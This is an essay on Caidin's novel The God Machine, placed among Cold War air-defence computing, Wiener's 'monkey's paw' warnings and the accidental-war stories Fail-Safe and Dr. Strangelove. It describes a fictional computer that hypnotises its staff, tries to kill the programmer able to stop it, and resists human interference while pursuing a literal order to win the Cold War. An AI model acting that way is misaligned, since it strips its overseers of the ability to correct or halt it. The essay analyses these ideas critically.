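# Martin Caidin's The God Machine and the Computer-Takeover Fiction of the Cold War

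## Computers and nuclear command in the 1950s and 1960s

*The God Machine*, a novel by the American aviation and space writer Martin Caidin, is about a secret US government computer that begins to control the people who run it. It appeared in 1968, ten years after the United States began using computers to direct its air defences.

The SF Encyclopedia's survey of computers in fiction, *Computers*, lists *The God Machine* with D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966) among stories of huge computers with delusions of grandeur. Both are takeover stories, in which a computer gains control over its builders or over humanity. The military computers of the period had much narrower duties.

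### SAGE

The first large system was SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, a computer network that tracked aircraft for US air defence. It began as a response to the Soviet atomic test of August 1949. According to Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT founded to build it, American radars then stood so far apart that a low-flying bomber could find a clear path to almost every US city. The solution was to set many radars close together, which required a system that could combine their reports while the aircraft were still in the air. In 1950, most computer manufacturers thought the idea absurd.

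Under SAGE, when a radar picked up an aircraft, equipment at the site sent the report by telephone line to the nearest direction centre, which had a computer on one floor and Air Force staff on another. The computer combined the reports from all its radars into a single map, worked out each aircraft's position and velocity, and drew the result on the operators' screens. An operator then decided what the aircraft was, with the help of flight plans the centre had received in advance. *A SAGE Defense*, from the Computer History Museum, explains that at some consoles the operator pointed a light gun at the screen to give an aircraft its identification number. If the aircraft was hostile, officers committed a weapon to it, and the computer calculated a course and sent steering data to the interceptor. After the fighters reported back, staff at the centre decided whether to send more or leave the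 remaining hostile aircraft to anti-aircraft missiles.

The first of these centres opened at McGuire Air Force Base in New Jersey on 1 July 1958. *Sage*, a paper by Everett, Zraket and Bennington, three of the system's builders, was given to visitors and describes how the centres worked. Each had more than a hundred officers and airmen. People were better suited than the computer to some jobs, according to the paper, and operators were "required for tactical judgments" such as identifying aircraft and committing weapons. The computer could force an urgent display onto an operator's screen, and a second, smaller screen could show him why the computer had rejected his action. Because the paper describes a design, it cannot show how tired crews behaved at night.

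SAGE could not order a nuclear strike on another country. It was connected to radars, airbases, anti-aircraft missile batteries, neighbouring centres and headquarters. The bombers and long-range missiles that would have attacked the Soviet Union belonged to the Strategic Air Command (SAC). The decision to use them lay with the "national authorities", meaning the president and the few people who could act in the president's place (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975). That study, *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, which the Institute for Defense Analyses wrote for the Pentagon, treats warning and retaliation as connected but separate problems. In the late 1950s the Air Force started work on nearly two dozen computerised command systems, and Volmar (2019), in *The Computer in the Garbage Can*, traces most of them back to SAGE. But a computer that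 both watched the sky and controlled the missiles, like the one in *Colossus*, was a novelist's invention.

### Fifteen minutes' warning

By the time SAGE reached full operation in 1963, the main danger came from missiles, which no interceptor could catch. A bomber needed hours to cross the Arctic. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official history for the Air Defense Command, records that Air Force planners estimated a missile's flight time from the Soviet Union at 33 to 46 minutes.

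The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) had three enormous radar stations, at Thule in Greenland, Clear in Alaska and Fylingdales in England. At Thule the main radars swept two flat, fan-shaped beams across the northern sky, one above the other. They measured a missile's speed and direction as it climbed through the beams. Because an unpowered warhead follows a predictable arc, a computer could then estimate where it would land to within about 300 miles. The system was expected to give at least 15 minutes' warning before impact.

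Those minutes mattered most to the bombers. In the early 1960s SAC kept half of its force ready to take off within fifteen minutes. Wainstein and colleagues point out that this was bearable because bombers could leave on a doubtful warning and return if it proved false. A missile could not be called back, so launching one on a false alarm would have started the war.

Short warning times made an automatic response tempting. Checking a radar report and waking the president both used up some of the few minutes available. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, puts the president's share of that time at perhaps ten minutes. For missiles launched from submarines off the coast, the special radars that the United States added in the later 1960s gave only three to seven minutes of warning in all. A machine that detected an attack and responded to it would use almost none of this time. It would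 also deny the enemy any hope of winning by killing the leadership first. Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) takes this reasoning to its extreme with its doomsday machine.

The Pentagon was already paying for an alternative to automatic retaliation. The new Polaris missiles, carried in submarines, and Minuteman missiles, buried in silos, could survive an attack and fire afterwards, so nobody had to hurry. If the force could wait, automatic retaliation was a poor answer to the shortage of time. Some officials in the early 1960s expected warning to matter less as these missiles replaced bombers. But bombers remained a large part of the force throughout the decade, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that warning was needed in any case, to give leaders time to think.

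### The moon over Thule

The new warning system produced a serious false alarm days after the Thule station began operating. On 5 October 1960, the rising moon set off a level five alarm, then the highest level, at the headquarters of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command in Colorado. The radar's pulses had bounced off the moon, nearly a quarter of a million miles away, and the equipment had classed the echoes as a possible missile threat.

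If the echoes had come from missiles, the computer should have predicted where they would land. People caught the mistake because it made no such predictions, and both NORAD and SAC treated the alarm as false. The echoes also took 20 minutes to move from the lower fan to the upper one, about half the time a missile would need for its whole journey. Ray does not say whether anyone at NORAD used that clue. Engineers later changed the equipment so that echoes from the moon no longer reached the computer.

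Nobody disputes the cause, but it is less certain how calm everyone was. The two official histories describe a routine judgement, but military institutions have reason to remember such a night that way. Wright, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, reports that the signals indicated an attack with 99.9 per cent certainty, and that accounts differ. Some describe a "sense of panic" before the staff sorted things out.

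The Air Force's requirement of November 1957 sensibly called for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, but it did not list the moon. The designers had evidently missed several other sources too, because cars and trucks driving near the antennas soon set off alarms, as did orbiting satellites and their debris later. The engineers fixed each fault after it appeared. An accidental war is a nuclear war that starts through a fault, a false alarm or an unauthorised order, without a decision by either government. Writers who imagined one did not need to invent the initial fault or false alarm.

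### Rule by experts

These systems also raised a political worry, since few voters or members of Congress could judge them. Dwight Eisenhower addressed this worry in his farewell speech as president on 17 January 1961. People remember the speech for the phrase "military-industrial complex", but he also warned that "public policy could itself become the captive of a scientific-technological elite". In the same passage he said the country should hold research in respect, but he feared technocratic control, meaning government by technical experts and their methods in place of political judgement.

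Days later Robert McNamara, until then the president of the Ford Motor Company, became secretary of defence under John F. Kennedy and came to personify the worry. He brought in economists from the RAND Corporation, the Air Force's research institute in California, to apply systems analysis to the military budget. In this method, analysts start with a stated objective, such as the ability to destroy a given set of targets after absorbing a first strike. They list the forces that might achieve it, estimate the cost and effectiveness of each, and compare the figures. Supporters thought this a great improvement on letting each service buy its favourite weapon. Many officers resented it when civilians who had never commanded in battle used these figures to overrule them.

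The table can show the cheapest way to reach an objective but not whether the objective is the right one, and nobody had any experience of nuclear war against which to test that. Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who in the 1940s had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, wrote in *God and Golem, Inc* (1964), "At present, there are no experts in atomic warfare." He suspected that people liked handing dangerous decisions to a device because it let them escape the blame, and he expected the official who pushed the button in the next war to ease his conscience that way.

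### Wiener and the monkey's paw

Wiener (1960) had made the larger argument four years earlier in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in the journal *Science*. He began by rejecting the popular and comforting belief that nothing can come out of a machine except what somebody has put into it. His evidence was a computer program that played checkers. It scored possible moves by weighing factors such as pieces lost and freedom to move, then reviewed past games and adjusted the weights to fit the ones that had ended in victory. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer with tactics the programmer had not foreseen.

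Speed makes this dangerous. A machine may finish its task long before anyone understands how it is doing it, and a person who can stop it must first know that it needs stopping. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he receives no signals about his body's position. He also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

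Wiener wrote that if people cannot interfere once the machine is running, they must make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He applied this to nuclear war, where he thought learning machines might well come to program the pushing of the button. They would have to train on war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably leave nobody alive. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might secure "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifice the nation to get it.

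Wiener illustrated the point with W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw". A retired soldier brings home from India a dried paw that grants three wishes to each of three owners. An old friend takes it from him and wishes for £200. Soon afterwards, machinery kills the friend's son at the factory where he works, and the company, admitting no responsibility, offers the family £200. The parents wish their son back, but when something knocks at the door in the dark, the father uses the last wish to send it away. Wiener wrote in his 1964 book that such magic "grants what you ask for, not what you should have asked for", and he expected automation to follow instructions just as literally. A machine told to win a war game would do so even by exterminating its own side, unless the definition of victory included survival.

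This is literal obedience, in which a machine carries out an instruction exactly as given, with results that the people who gave it did not foresee. The machine needs no malice and no independent will, meaning aims that nobody gave it. Wiener did not always separate literal obedience from independent will. His tales of literal-minded magic include the fisherman and the jinni from the *Arabian Nights*, but that jinni is not obeying a careless wish. After centuries shut in a jar, it has decided for itself to kill whoever lets it out. In the 1960 article, Wiener also compares clever machines to the educated Greek slaves of less intelligent Roman masters, and his warning that "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together" is closer to the takeover stories than anything he wrote about the monkey's paw.

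Wiener accepted, up to a point, that engineers could build in safeguards, and said he would hate to ride in the first self-steering car unless it had a handle he could use to take over. He called "failsafe" devices, which make a machine break down in a harmless way, useful against dangers that people already understood but of very little value "against a danger whose nature has not been already recognized". The moon over Thule was a danger of this second kind, but it did no harm because the station only gave warning, and the people who stood between the alarm and the weapons had a second piece of evidence to check.

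Other parts of the case are weaker. Checkers has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the program's success is little evidence of how well a machine would manage a war. Wiener's only support for the claim that the United States and the Soviet Union were toying with learning machines to time a nuclear attack was that he knew of nothing to contradict it. The argument about badly stated purposes does not depend on either point, because it holds for any process that runs too fast to correct, whether or not the machine learns.

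### Ruling machines in earlier fiction

Machines had governed people in fiction long before this, sometimes well. The SF Encyclopedia describes Isaac Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) as an early argument for a society run by machines, while Philip K. Dick's *Vulcan's Hammer* (1960) depicts a revolt against one. Franklin's *Computers in Fiction* (2000) goes back as far as E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which a central machine makes every decision for humanity until it breaks down and civilisation ends. In Kurt Vonnegut's *Player Piano* (1952), a small class of technocrats has all the meaningful work, and a computer called EPICAC XIV holds the real political power.

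## The God Machine: the story, the computer and its readers

Martin Caidin (1927–1997) was a pilot who made his living writing about aircraft and spaceflight. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Caidin, Martin*, he wrote more than 80 nonfiction books, and his firm supplied radio and television with technical information. His first novel, *The Long Night* (1956), follows the people of one city after a sudden attack has destroyed a hundred cities. *Marooned* (1964), about an astronaut trapped in orbit, was more successful and became a film with Gregory Peck. In his best-known novel, *Cyborg* (1972), doctors rebuild an injured test pilot with artificial limbs. It inspired the television series *The Six Million Dollar Man*.

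The science fiction writer Lester del Rey, who had met Caidin several times on an all-night radio programme, reviewed *The God Machine* for the magazine *If* in November 1969. He remembered Caidin as a keen young fan who wrote letters to the science fiction magazines, and later as an expert on NASA. Caidin had earned much of his income by promoting the agency, yet he used *Marooned* to attack much of what it was doing. Del Rey thought Caidin had written *The God Machine*, like *Marooned*, because he felt he had to.

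E. P. Dutton published the novel on 29 March 1968. Author Wars lists the hardback at 316 pages and $5.95. Bantam followed in February 1969 with a 75-cent paperback, the edition del Rey reviewed, and Baen Books reissued the novel in June 1989, according to Author Wars.

### Rand and Project 79

Steve Rand, the narrator, is a mathematical genius just out of college when he joins Project 79, a secret government project to build a computer that can think. His job is to program it, according to Kirkus Reviews' *The God Machine* (1968). In the publisher's description on PaperBackSwap's *The God Machine*, a scheme called Project Pied Piper has drawn many of the country's brightest people into government service, and Rand is the latest. The description also calls him a "hacker", a word that suits the 1989 reissue better than a novel of 1968.

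When the novel opens, somebody has already tried to kill Rand. He soon becomes convinced that the computer was responsible, according to Vineyard's *Two by MARTIN CAIDIN* (2016). A blogger who reviewed the novel in *"The God Machine" by Martin Caidin (1968)* (2021) expected a fast thriller after this opening but found a great deal of talk. Much of it is about cybernetics: how one might build a thinking computer, what its motives might be at any given time, and how its thinking would differ from a person's. Caidin also brings in bionics, the replacement of body parts with machinery, which he took up again in *Cyborg*.

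The staff have to decide what to put into the machine. By the time it is complete, del Rey writes, everything we know has gone into it. In a passage that the blogger copied out, one of Caidin's characters warns that much of the material will be wrong, distorted or misleading, and says of the world's knowledge, "No one can verify its accuracy because much of it is opinion." The speaker's example is the Earth's natural environment. If the programmers entered everything known about it and asked the computer to explain a scientific puzzle, the computer would often fail, because people do not know enough about the environment for the memory to contain the answer. The speaker recalls that a man named Selig Albracht once said in sympathy that a computer in this position would "throw up in the programming room" if it could.

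This danger differs from the one in Wiener's monkey's paw, where the wish itself is the problem. A computer with a well-chosen purpose can still reach a disastrous conclusion from false information, and a bigger memory does not help if nobody can check what is in it. Kirkus Reviews says Caidin's machine can do everything except lie or fabricate. Such a machine could still be wrong, and people who knew it could not lie might trust its mistakes more. None of the reviewers traces the takeover to a particular false fact, however, so the passage may matter more as a warning about computers in general than as part of the plot.

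Rand comes to suspect that the computer is taking over the people who are supposed to control it. According to an August 2013 reader review on Goodreads' page for *The God Machine*, he believes it has the rest of the staff under hypnosis. That makes it hard for him to know whom to trust. He finds two allies, a security agent and a mathematician, and together they face an almost invulnerable machine. Del Rey explains that its designers made it that way to protect it from human tampering, and that they also made it "totally autocratic".

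From then on, Rand and the computer try to kill each other. To destroy the computer, which sees nearly everything, Rand has to get inside it and reach a radioactive core that could kill him. Del Rey found the device Caidin uses for this last fight ingenious but contrived, and did not reveal what it was. Vineyard also does not reveal the outcome.

### What the computer was for

Readers disagree about the purpose of Project 79. Del Rey describes a master computer that will handle all of America's war efforts. Henry Spencer (1998) writes in *$6 Million Man*, a message to an online forum on space history, that the computer was "built solely as a research project".

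Both descriptions can be true if the research had a hidden purpose, and *Martin Caidin*, an anonymous entry on the storytelling wiki TV Tropes, reports that it did. In this account, the United States is racing to build the first true artificial intelligence, but the project turns out to have secret directives to find a winning solution to the "game" of the Cold War. Some of the staff could therefore think of their work as research while whoever wrote the directives was looking for a way to beat the Soviet Union.

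The machine's construction supports this reading. Researchers need to open up an experimental computer and change it, so they would have no reason to make it resist tampering, but there would be reason to protect a computer that has to keep working through a war. The PaperBackSwap description also has Rand developing the machine for the military, and E. R. Everett, another reader on Goodreads, calls it a military project whose learning computer makes decisions that affect political policy. Spencer was writing thirty years after the novel appeared, though it was one of only two Caidin books he had kept, and he was mainly interested in the computer's motive.

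Project 79 is best understood as a military project in the form of research. Del Rey may still have made the computer sound more like a working weapon than it is. He writes that it "will" handle the war effort, and he is the only one of these readers to mention that it is leading the world towards nuclear catastrophe. None of them describes it as having its own missiles, as Colossus does.

### From the order to the takeover

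An order to find a winning solution treats the Cold War as a problem in game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Analysts at the RAND Corporation had used game theory to study nuclear strategy since the 1950s. Caidin's hero is also named Rand, which may or may not be deliberate. A game in this sense has players, a set of moves open to each, and a payoff for every combination of moves. A solution specifies the moves the players should choose. The standard theory assumes that the players are rational, meaning that each consistently picks whatever serves its aims best, but real countries are full of people who panic, disagree and vote their governments out.

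According to the TV Tropes contributor, the plot then depends on an accident. The one programmer with enough authority and experience to distrust the new machine, evidently Rand, is laid up when the computer observes an epileptic seizure. The computer learns from the seizure that a way to make an irrational, individualistic species behave rationally as a group is to "remove irrationality, democracy and free will".

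The contributor does not explain how a seizure could teach a computer this. In a seizure, abnormal electrical activity in the brain can take over a person's body against their will, and in some people a flickering light can trigger one. A computer that saw this might conclude that an outside signal can override the will. That would explain the hypnosis the Goodreads reader describes, but the link is conjecture.

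If people's freedom to choose prevents a winning solution, a computer ordered to find one has a reason to take that freedom away. The people it can reach are the staff of Project 79. It also has a reason to get rid of Rand, who knows enough to stop it. Nobody had to tell it to control people. Its directives called for victory without listing what the country wanted to keep. The United States would win by giving up the democracy it was supposed to be defending, much as the machine in Wiener's example wins a war game by sacrificing its own side.

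The reader who wrote on Goodreads in 2013 objected to this, calling the machine's logic "quite illogical" because it goes to extremes where a subtler approach would work better. The attempt on Rand's life is a good example, since it fails and puts him on his guard. A computer that can hypnotise the rest of the staff could presumably have tried hypnotising Rand first, or waited. A failed murder is a poor move even for a machine that pursues nothing except winning because nobody has given it a sense of proportion. The most likely explanation is that Caidin wanted an exciting first chapter.

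### Whether it wakes up

Spencer thought the computer's motive was the one thing Caidin got exactly right. The computer "remains a big fast moron" that follows its orders mindlessly, he wrote, without developing a consciousness, acting independently or even reinterpreting its purpose. Its tasks seem straightforward and plausible, but the people who assigned them had not foreseen what they implied. The computer threatens the world because it is unusually fast and capable. The Goodreads reader of 2013 likewise describes a supercomputer that takes its directives to their logical limit.

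Other readers describe a machine with a mind of its own. The blogger writes of its "malignant consciousness" and "nefarious designs". J. Kühl, who reviewed the novel on Goodreads in 2024, calls it a sentient entity with its own motivations and desires. Vineyard writes only that it may have achieved true artificial intelligence.

Kühl's review is weak evidence because it mentions no characters or events. Kühl also writes that the builders designed the machine to benefit humanity, which is hard to reconcile with a secret order to win the Cold War. The blogger's account deserves more weight because it quotes a passage and describes the book's discussions in some detail. But neither reader mentions anything the computer wants for itself. The TV Tropes contributor describes an order that would lead it to seek control. That account comes from one anonymous reader, but it agrees with what Spencer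 and the 2013 reader remembered.

A computer could also be conscious but have no independent will, pursuing only the aim its builders gave it. In that case, the blogger and Spencer would both be partly right. Rand, who narrates the story, could not easily tell whether the machine has a will of its own, because he can observe only what it does. Since it is trying to kill him, he may well describe it as a malignant being either way.

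A smaller difficulty is the TV Tropes contributor's choice to list the novel under "Zeroth Law Rebellion", a name borrowed from Isaac Asimov's robot stories. In those stories, the Zeroth Law puts the good of humanity above a robot's duties to any particular person. The wiki applies the label to machines that turn on people by reinterpreting their instructions. Spencer denies that Caidin's computer reinterprets anything, and in the contributor's own summary the order to win never changes. The computer discovers a method that nobody had thought to forbid. The better-supported reading is therefore that the computer obeys its directives literally and works out for itself how to achieve the aim they set.

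The SF Encyclopedia groups the novel with *Colossus* and discusses stories about computers that become self-aware in a separate paragraph, which doesn't mention Caidin. This fits Spencer's view, although a machine would need some opinion of itself to have the "delusions of grandeur" that the survey attributes to both computers. "Delusions" is also an odd word for a computer that has correctly worked out how to do what it was told.

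### The reviews

The first review, in the 1 March 1968 issue of Kirkus Reviews, four weeks before publication, was dismissive. The reviewer joked that a machine unable to fabricate could not have made up a story like this, though in some leaden stretches it seemed that it could. To show readers what to expect, the reviewer quoted a string of jargon in capital letters, beginning "INSPECTION RANDOM PATTERN CHECK", and placed the likely audience somewhere between *Argosy*, a magazine of men's adventure stories, and *Scientific American*. The joke is a fair criticism of the style, but the review barely explains why the machine turns on its programmers.

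Del Rey took the novel more seriously. He found it smoother than Caidin's earlier fiction, with better characters, and he thought Caidin knew enough about the man and the machine to make their fight a good one. He saw beneath the action an attempt to tell readers "how it really is in the world of burgeoning military power", and he was disappointed that Caidin did not sustain it to the end. The hero has to have his final fight "for story purposes", and the main theme "suffers badly" during it. Del Rey hoped Caidin would return to the theme in a sequel or another novel.

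The reviewer knew Caidin and ended by predicting that he might one day outdo most of the major novelists of the time, so his praise should be discounted somewhat. His criticism is more persuasive. The directives make the novel a story about officials who secretly tell a machine to win without thinking through what winning might require. Rand's duel with the machine can decide whether he survives, but it leaves open who should have been allowed to give such an order, and the same officials could build another computer.

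Vineyard, who reviewed the book in 2016 after rereading it a few years earlier, cared less about the theme. He called the plot "the old supercomputer takes over the world trope" and thought the novel perhaps less thoughtful than *Colossus* or Charles Eric Maine's *B.E.A.S.T.*, but added that "you can't fault it as storytelling". The immediacy of Rand's narration and its sex scenes, which were fairly explicit for 1968, reminded him of Mickey Spillane's violent, best-selling detective novels. The blogger complained that the book's women are servants, sex objects or both. Rand admits to some insensitivity towards women, but the blogger suspected that the portrayal reflected Caidin's own preferences.

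These two also disagree about the pace. Vineyard praises the suspense, while the blogger warns off anyone who wants a fast thriller. Both could be right if, as a Goodreads reader says, the story builds slowly and becomes a page-turner in the last hundred pages. That would also fit del Rey's complaint, since he thought the theme got lost in the part that moves fastest.

Hardly anyone defends the novel's technology. Spencer called it "ludicrous" and did not rate Caidin's technical accuracy highly in general. He kept the book for its account of how a computer could become dangerous, which does not depend on how the hardware works. Goodreads ratings are mildly favourable. Of 80 people who had rated the novel, 36 gave it four or five stars and 13 gave it one or two. One admirer, who first found the book in her high school library, said it "rather vanished without a trace".

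The blogger wrote that the novel is pretty much the much more famous film *WarGames* (1983) without the modems and the girlfriend. In the film, a teenager uses a modem to break into a military computer that plays nuclear war as a game. The blogger wondered whether the resemblance was accidental but offered no evidence that the filmmakers knew the book. Caidin's computer finds a way to win a nuclear war, whereas the film's computer plays through every version of one, finds that nobody wins, and gives up the game.

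Caidin's later fiction was not generally opposed to intelligent machinery. In *Cyborg* and its sequels, the machinery is part of the hero's body, and he uses it on secret missions. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, Caidin's fiction about people joined to machines shows a conviction that humans should and will be in command. Rand shares this conviction, but the designers of the computer he works on have deliberately put it beyond human interference.

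## Accidental war: Fail-Safe and Dr. Strangelove

Caidin's computer has an aim and works out how to achieve it. The machines in *Fail-Safe* and *Dr. Strangelove*, the best-known stories of accidental war from the early 1960s, have no plan. They pass on orders, block messages and set off bombs, and millions of people still die.

Both stories depend on the fail-safe point, where airborne bombers must turn back unless they receive a positive order to attack. The Air Force called this arrangement "positive control". Bombers that receive no order return home, whatever the reason, but the arrangement offers no protection against a false order that looks genuine.

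### The blown condenser

Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler, both professors of political science, published *Fail-Safe* in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis. According to Time's *Fact & Fiction*, the novel had sold 280,000 copies by the time Hollywood bought it for $500,000. Sidney Lumet's film, with Henry Fonda as the president, came out in October 1964.

The novel is set in 1967. American radar picks up an unidentified aircraft near Greenland, and SAC sends its bombers to their fail-safe points. The intruder is an off-course airliner, and most of the bombers go home. But at SAC headquarters in Omaha, an electrical condenser has blown in one of six "fail-safe machines". The fault turns on a red light in a black box in the cockpit of one squadron commander, Colonel Grady. The code numbers in the box match those in the secret packets that he and his co-pilot carry. Grady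 tries to check the order with Omaha, but Soviet jamming blocks his radio. He concludes that a valid code and a jammed radio can only mean war, and his six bombers head for Moscow.

By the time the jamming stops, it is too late to recall the bombers. Grady has been trained to assume that a late recall is probably a Soviet trick, so he ignores the president's voice on the radio and, in the film, his own wife's. American fighters run out of fuel chasing the bombers and fall into the Arctic Ocean. The president then helps the Soviets shoot his own planes down. An American general advises the Soviet air defence commander to ignore one of the last three bombers because it carries decoys and no bombs. The Soviet commander also suspects a trick and goes after all three, and Grady gets through.

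To prove that the attack was an accident, the president promises the Soviet leader that if Moscow is destroyed, an American bomber will destroy New York. The president's wife is visiting New York, and he does not warn her. A general who is an old friend of the president drops the bombs and then kills himself. Wheeler had first used the story in 1959 under the title "Abraham '59", after the biblical father who was ready to sacrifice his son. The offer makes some sense, since no government would destroy its own largest city to cover up a deliberate attack, and by then the Soviets have no reason to believe a lesser offer. Even so, Brians, in *Nuclear Holocausts*, a survey of atomic war in fiction, finds this ending the least persuasive part of the novel. He is more convinced by the earlier chapters, in which Cold War hostility makes disaster almost inevitable once the forces are on high alert.

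The characters also argue about the machines. *How Safe is Fail-Safe*, a newspaper review of July 1963, highlights an assurance to a visiting congressman that the system is infallible. In Lumet's film, however, Knapp, an electronics manufacturer, admits to the congressman that more complex systems are more prone to accidents, and that their mistakes can be too fast and subtle for a person to catch. The congressman objects that nobody voted to take such a chance. Near the end, when the Soviet premier says that no human being was at fault, the president replies that they both let their machines get out of hand.

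In their preface to *Fail-Safe*, Burdick and Wheeler claim "substantial agreement among experts" that accidental war is possible and becomes more likely as defence systems grow more complex. They add that "the laws of probability assure us that ultimately it will occur". The claim of expert agreement was doubtful. At about the same time, Goldstein and Miller wrote in *Accidental War* that there were no experts on the subject, only people with more or less vivid imaginations who read the newspapers and the RAND reports.

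The second claim holds only if the yearly chance of an accidental war does not fall too quickly, an assumption the preface leaves out. If the chance is the same every year, say *p*, then the chance of avoiding a war for *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. With a chance of one in a hundred each year, a war becomes more likely than not after about 69 years. But if the chance starts at one in a hundred and halves every year as engineers find and fix faults, the chance that the war ever happens stays below 2 per cent. Burdick was more careful when he told the editor Norman Cousins that such an accident was inevitable under present circumstances, since that wording allows for the risk to fall if circumstances change.

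### The general and the decoder

The plot of *Dr. Strangelove* comes mostly from *Red Alert*, a 1958 thriller by Peter George, a former Royal Air Force officer who wrote the screenplay with Kubrick and Terry Southern. *Fail-Safe* resembled *Red Alert* so closely that George and Kubrick sued for copyright infringement. After an out-of-court settlement, Columbia Pictures released both films, with *Dr. Strangelove* first.

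*Dr. Strangelove*, written by Kubrick, Southern and George, starts with a mad general instead of the blown condenser in Burdick and Wheeler's *Fail-Safe*. General Jack D. Ripper, who commands an Air Force base, believes that fluoride in drinking water is a Communist plot. He orders thirty-four of his B-52 bombers, waiting at their fail-safe points two hours from their targets, to carry out "Wing Attack Plan R". This emergency plan lets a lower-ranking commander order nuclear retaliation if a surprise attack has cut off the leaders in Washington. It was meant to convince the Soviets that they could not escape punishment by killing the president. The president approved the plan but has forgotten doing so. The bomber crews can hardly believe the order, but they ask for confirmation and get it. Major Kong, one of the pilots, reasons that Ripper would never have sent it unless the Soviets had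 already hit Washington.

Ripper hopes the president will have no choice but to send the rest of SAC to join the attack. General Turgidson, the president's senior military adviser, recommends doing so and estimates American losses at "no more than ten to twenty million killed, tops". In *Fail-Safe* the civilian strategist Groteschele also wants to turn the accident into a full attack, but the presidents in both stories refuse.

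The bombers cannot receive a recall order because Plan R switches their radios through a device called the CRM 114, which keeps out fake Soviet orders by blocking every message that does not begin with a secret three-letter code. Only Ripper knows the code, and he shoots himself before anyone can make him reveal it. There are 17,576 possible codes, and Turgidson estimates that the Air Force would need two and a half days to transmit them all. Mandrake, a British officer on Ripper's staff, works out the right one from the phrases "Peace on Earth" and "Purity of Essence" on the general's notepad, but he has to find change for a payphone before he can tell the president.

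The recall reaches 30 of the 34 aircraft. The Air Force believes the Soviets have shot down the other four, but Kong's is still flying. A Soviet missile has damaged it and knocked out all its radios, including the CRM 114. Franklin blames the failed recall on "a B-52's damaged computer", but in the film the CRM 114 is only a radio decoder that compares a message's first letters with the ones on its dials. Kubrick asked George in 1963 whether such a failure was believable. After consulting a military contact, George replied that he could see no other practical way to make the bombers impossible to recall.

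Kong's crew are also too good at their jobs. Losing fuel, they switch to a nearer target just as the president advises the Soviet premier to concentrate his defences around the original targets. When the bomb doors jam, Kong climbs down and repairs the wiring.

### The doomsday machine

One bomb is enough to end the world because the Soviet Union has secretly built a doomsday machine that will automatically destroy human life if an enemy attacks the country or if anyone tries to disarm the machine. The Soviet ambassador explains that it would cover the earth in radioactive fallout for 93 years.

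The president calls this madness, and Dr. Strangelove, his scientific adviser, explains why the machine has to work this way. Deterrence depends on what the enemy believes will happen after an attack. Once the bombs have fallen, a leader who can still choose has no good reason to kill everyone left on earth, including his own people. "It is not a thing a sane man would do," the ambassador says. An enemy who expects the leader to be sane may therefore attack and count on his restraint. An automatic machine removes that choice. It must also be irreversible, because otherwise an enemy could attack first and then bargain with the leader, or threaten him, until he switched it off.

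The same reasoning rules out secrecy. A secret machine adds the danger of destroying the world without deterring an attack, because the enemy doesn't know to fear it. Strangelove angrily asks the ambassador why his country did not tell the world. The ambassador answers that the premier loves surprises and was going to announce the machine at the Party Congress on Monday.

The doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove* comes from *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) by Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation and one of several models for Strangelove. Kahn imagined a computer deep underground, connected to sensors all over the United States, that would destroy the earth if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country. He did not want anyone to build it. He used it to show that a deterrent has to be controllable as well as frightening and certain. In the film, Strangelove likewise says that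 he commissioned a study from the "Bland corporation" and concluded that the machine was not a practical deterrent. The fictional Soviets built theirs because it was cheap, and because they had read in the *New York Times* that the Americans were working on one.

Announcing the machine a week earlier might have stopped Ripper, if any threat could have stopped a man with his beliefs. But it would not have prevented an attack caused by a blown condenser, because deterrence works only on people who are deciding whether to attack.

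The film's important computers are inside the doomsday machine, and they work correctly. The programmers have stored "a specific and clearly defined set of circumstances" on tape, and a single bomb from a crippled aircraft evidently fits the definition. The machine carries out its instructions literally, without learning or any will of its own.

### The denials

Officials and experts said at the time that none of this could happen. General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, called the incidents in *Fail-Safe* "deliberate lies". Both films carry a notice stating the official position that the safeguards would prevent such events. The Air Force also made its own film, *SAC Command Post*, to show that an unauthorised attack could not start a war. It apparently never showed the film to the public, perhaps because advertising SAC's readiness for nuclear war did not suit President Johnson's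 attempt to improve relations with Moscow (Burr 2010, *The Air Force versus Hollywood*). William Burr works at the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that obtains and publishes secret government records.

Time objected to the novel on technical grounds. SAC had no fail-safe machines and no black boxes, and a pilot could attack only on an oral order that the crew had authenticated. The magazine accused Burdick and Wheeler of "a complete reversal of the actual fail-safe principle". That goes too far, because the novel's bombers do turn back when they receive no order. But a failed component usually sends no signal, and it is hard to see how a blown condenser could produce a code that matched the one in Grady's packet.

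The philosopher Sidney Hook attacked the novel in a short booklet, *The Fail-Safe Fallacy* (1963). Hook (1964) explained in a letter that he objected to the novel's claim to tell the "truth" about the inescapability of accidental war. He also feared that hysteria about accidents could lead the West to cut its defences, which would make the Communists bolder and harder to negotiate with. The drama critic Robert Brustein mocked this prediction in a reply. Brustein thought *Fail-Safe* was trash and said that nobody except Hook had taken its claims seriously, though the Air Force evidently had.

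Hook was right about inevitability, since the preface does not establish it. The official assurances are another matter.

### Locks and delegated authority

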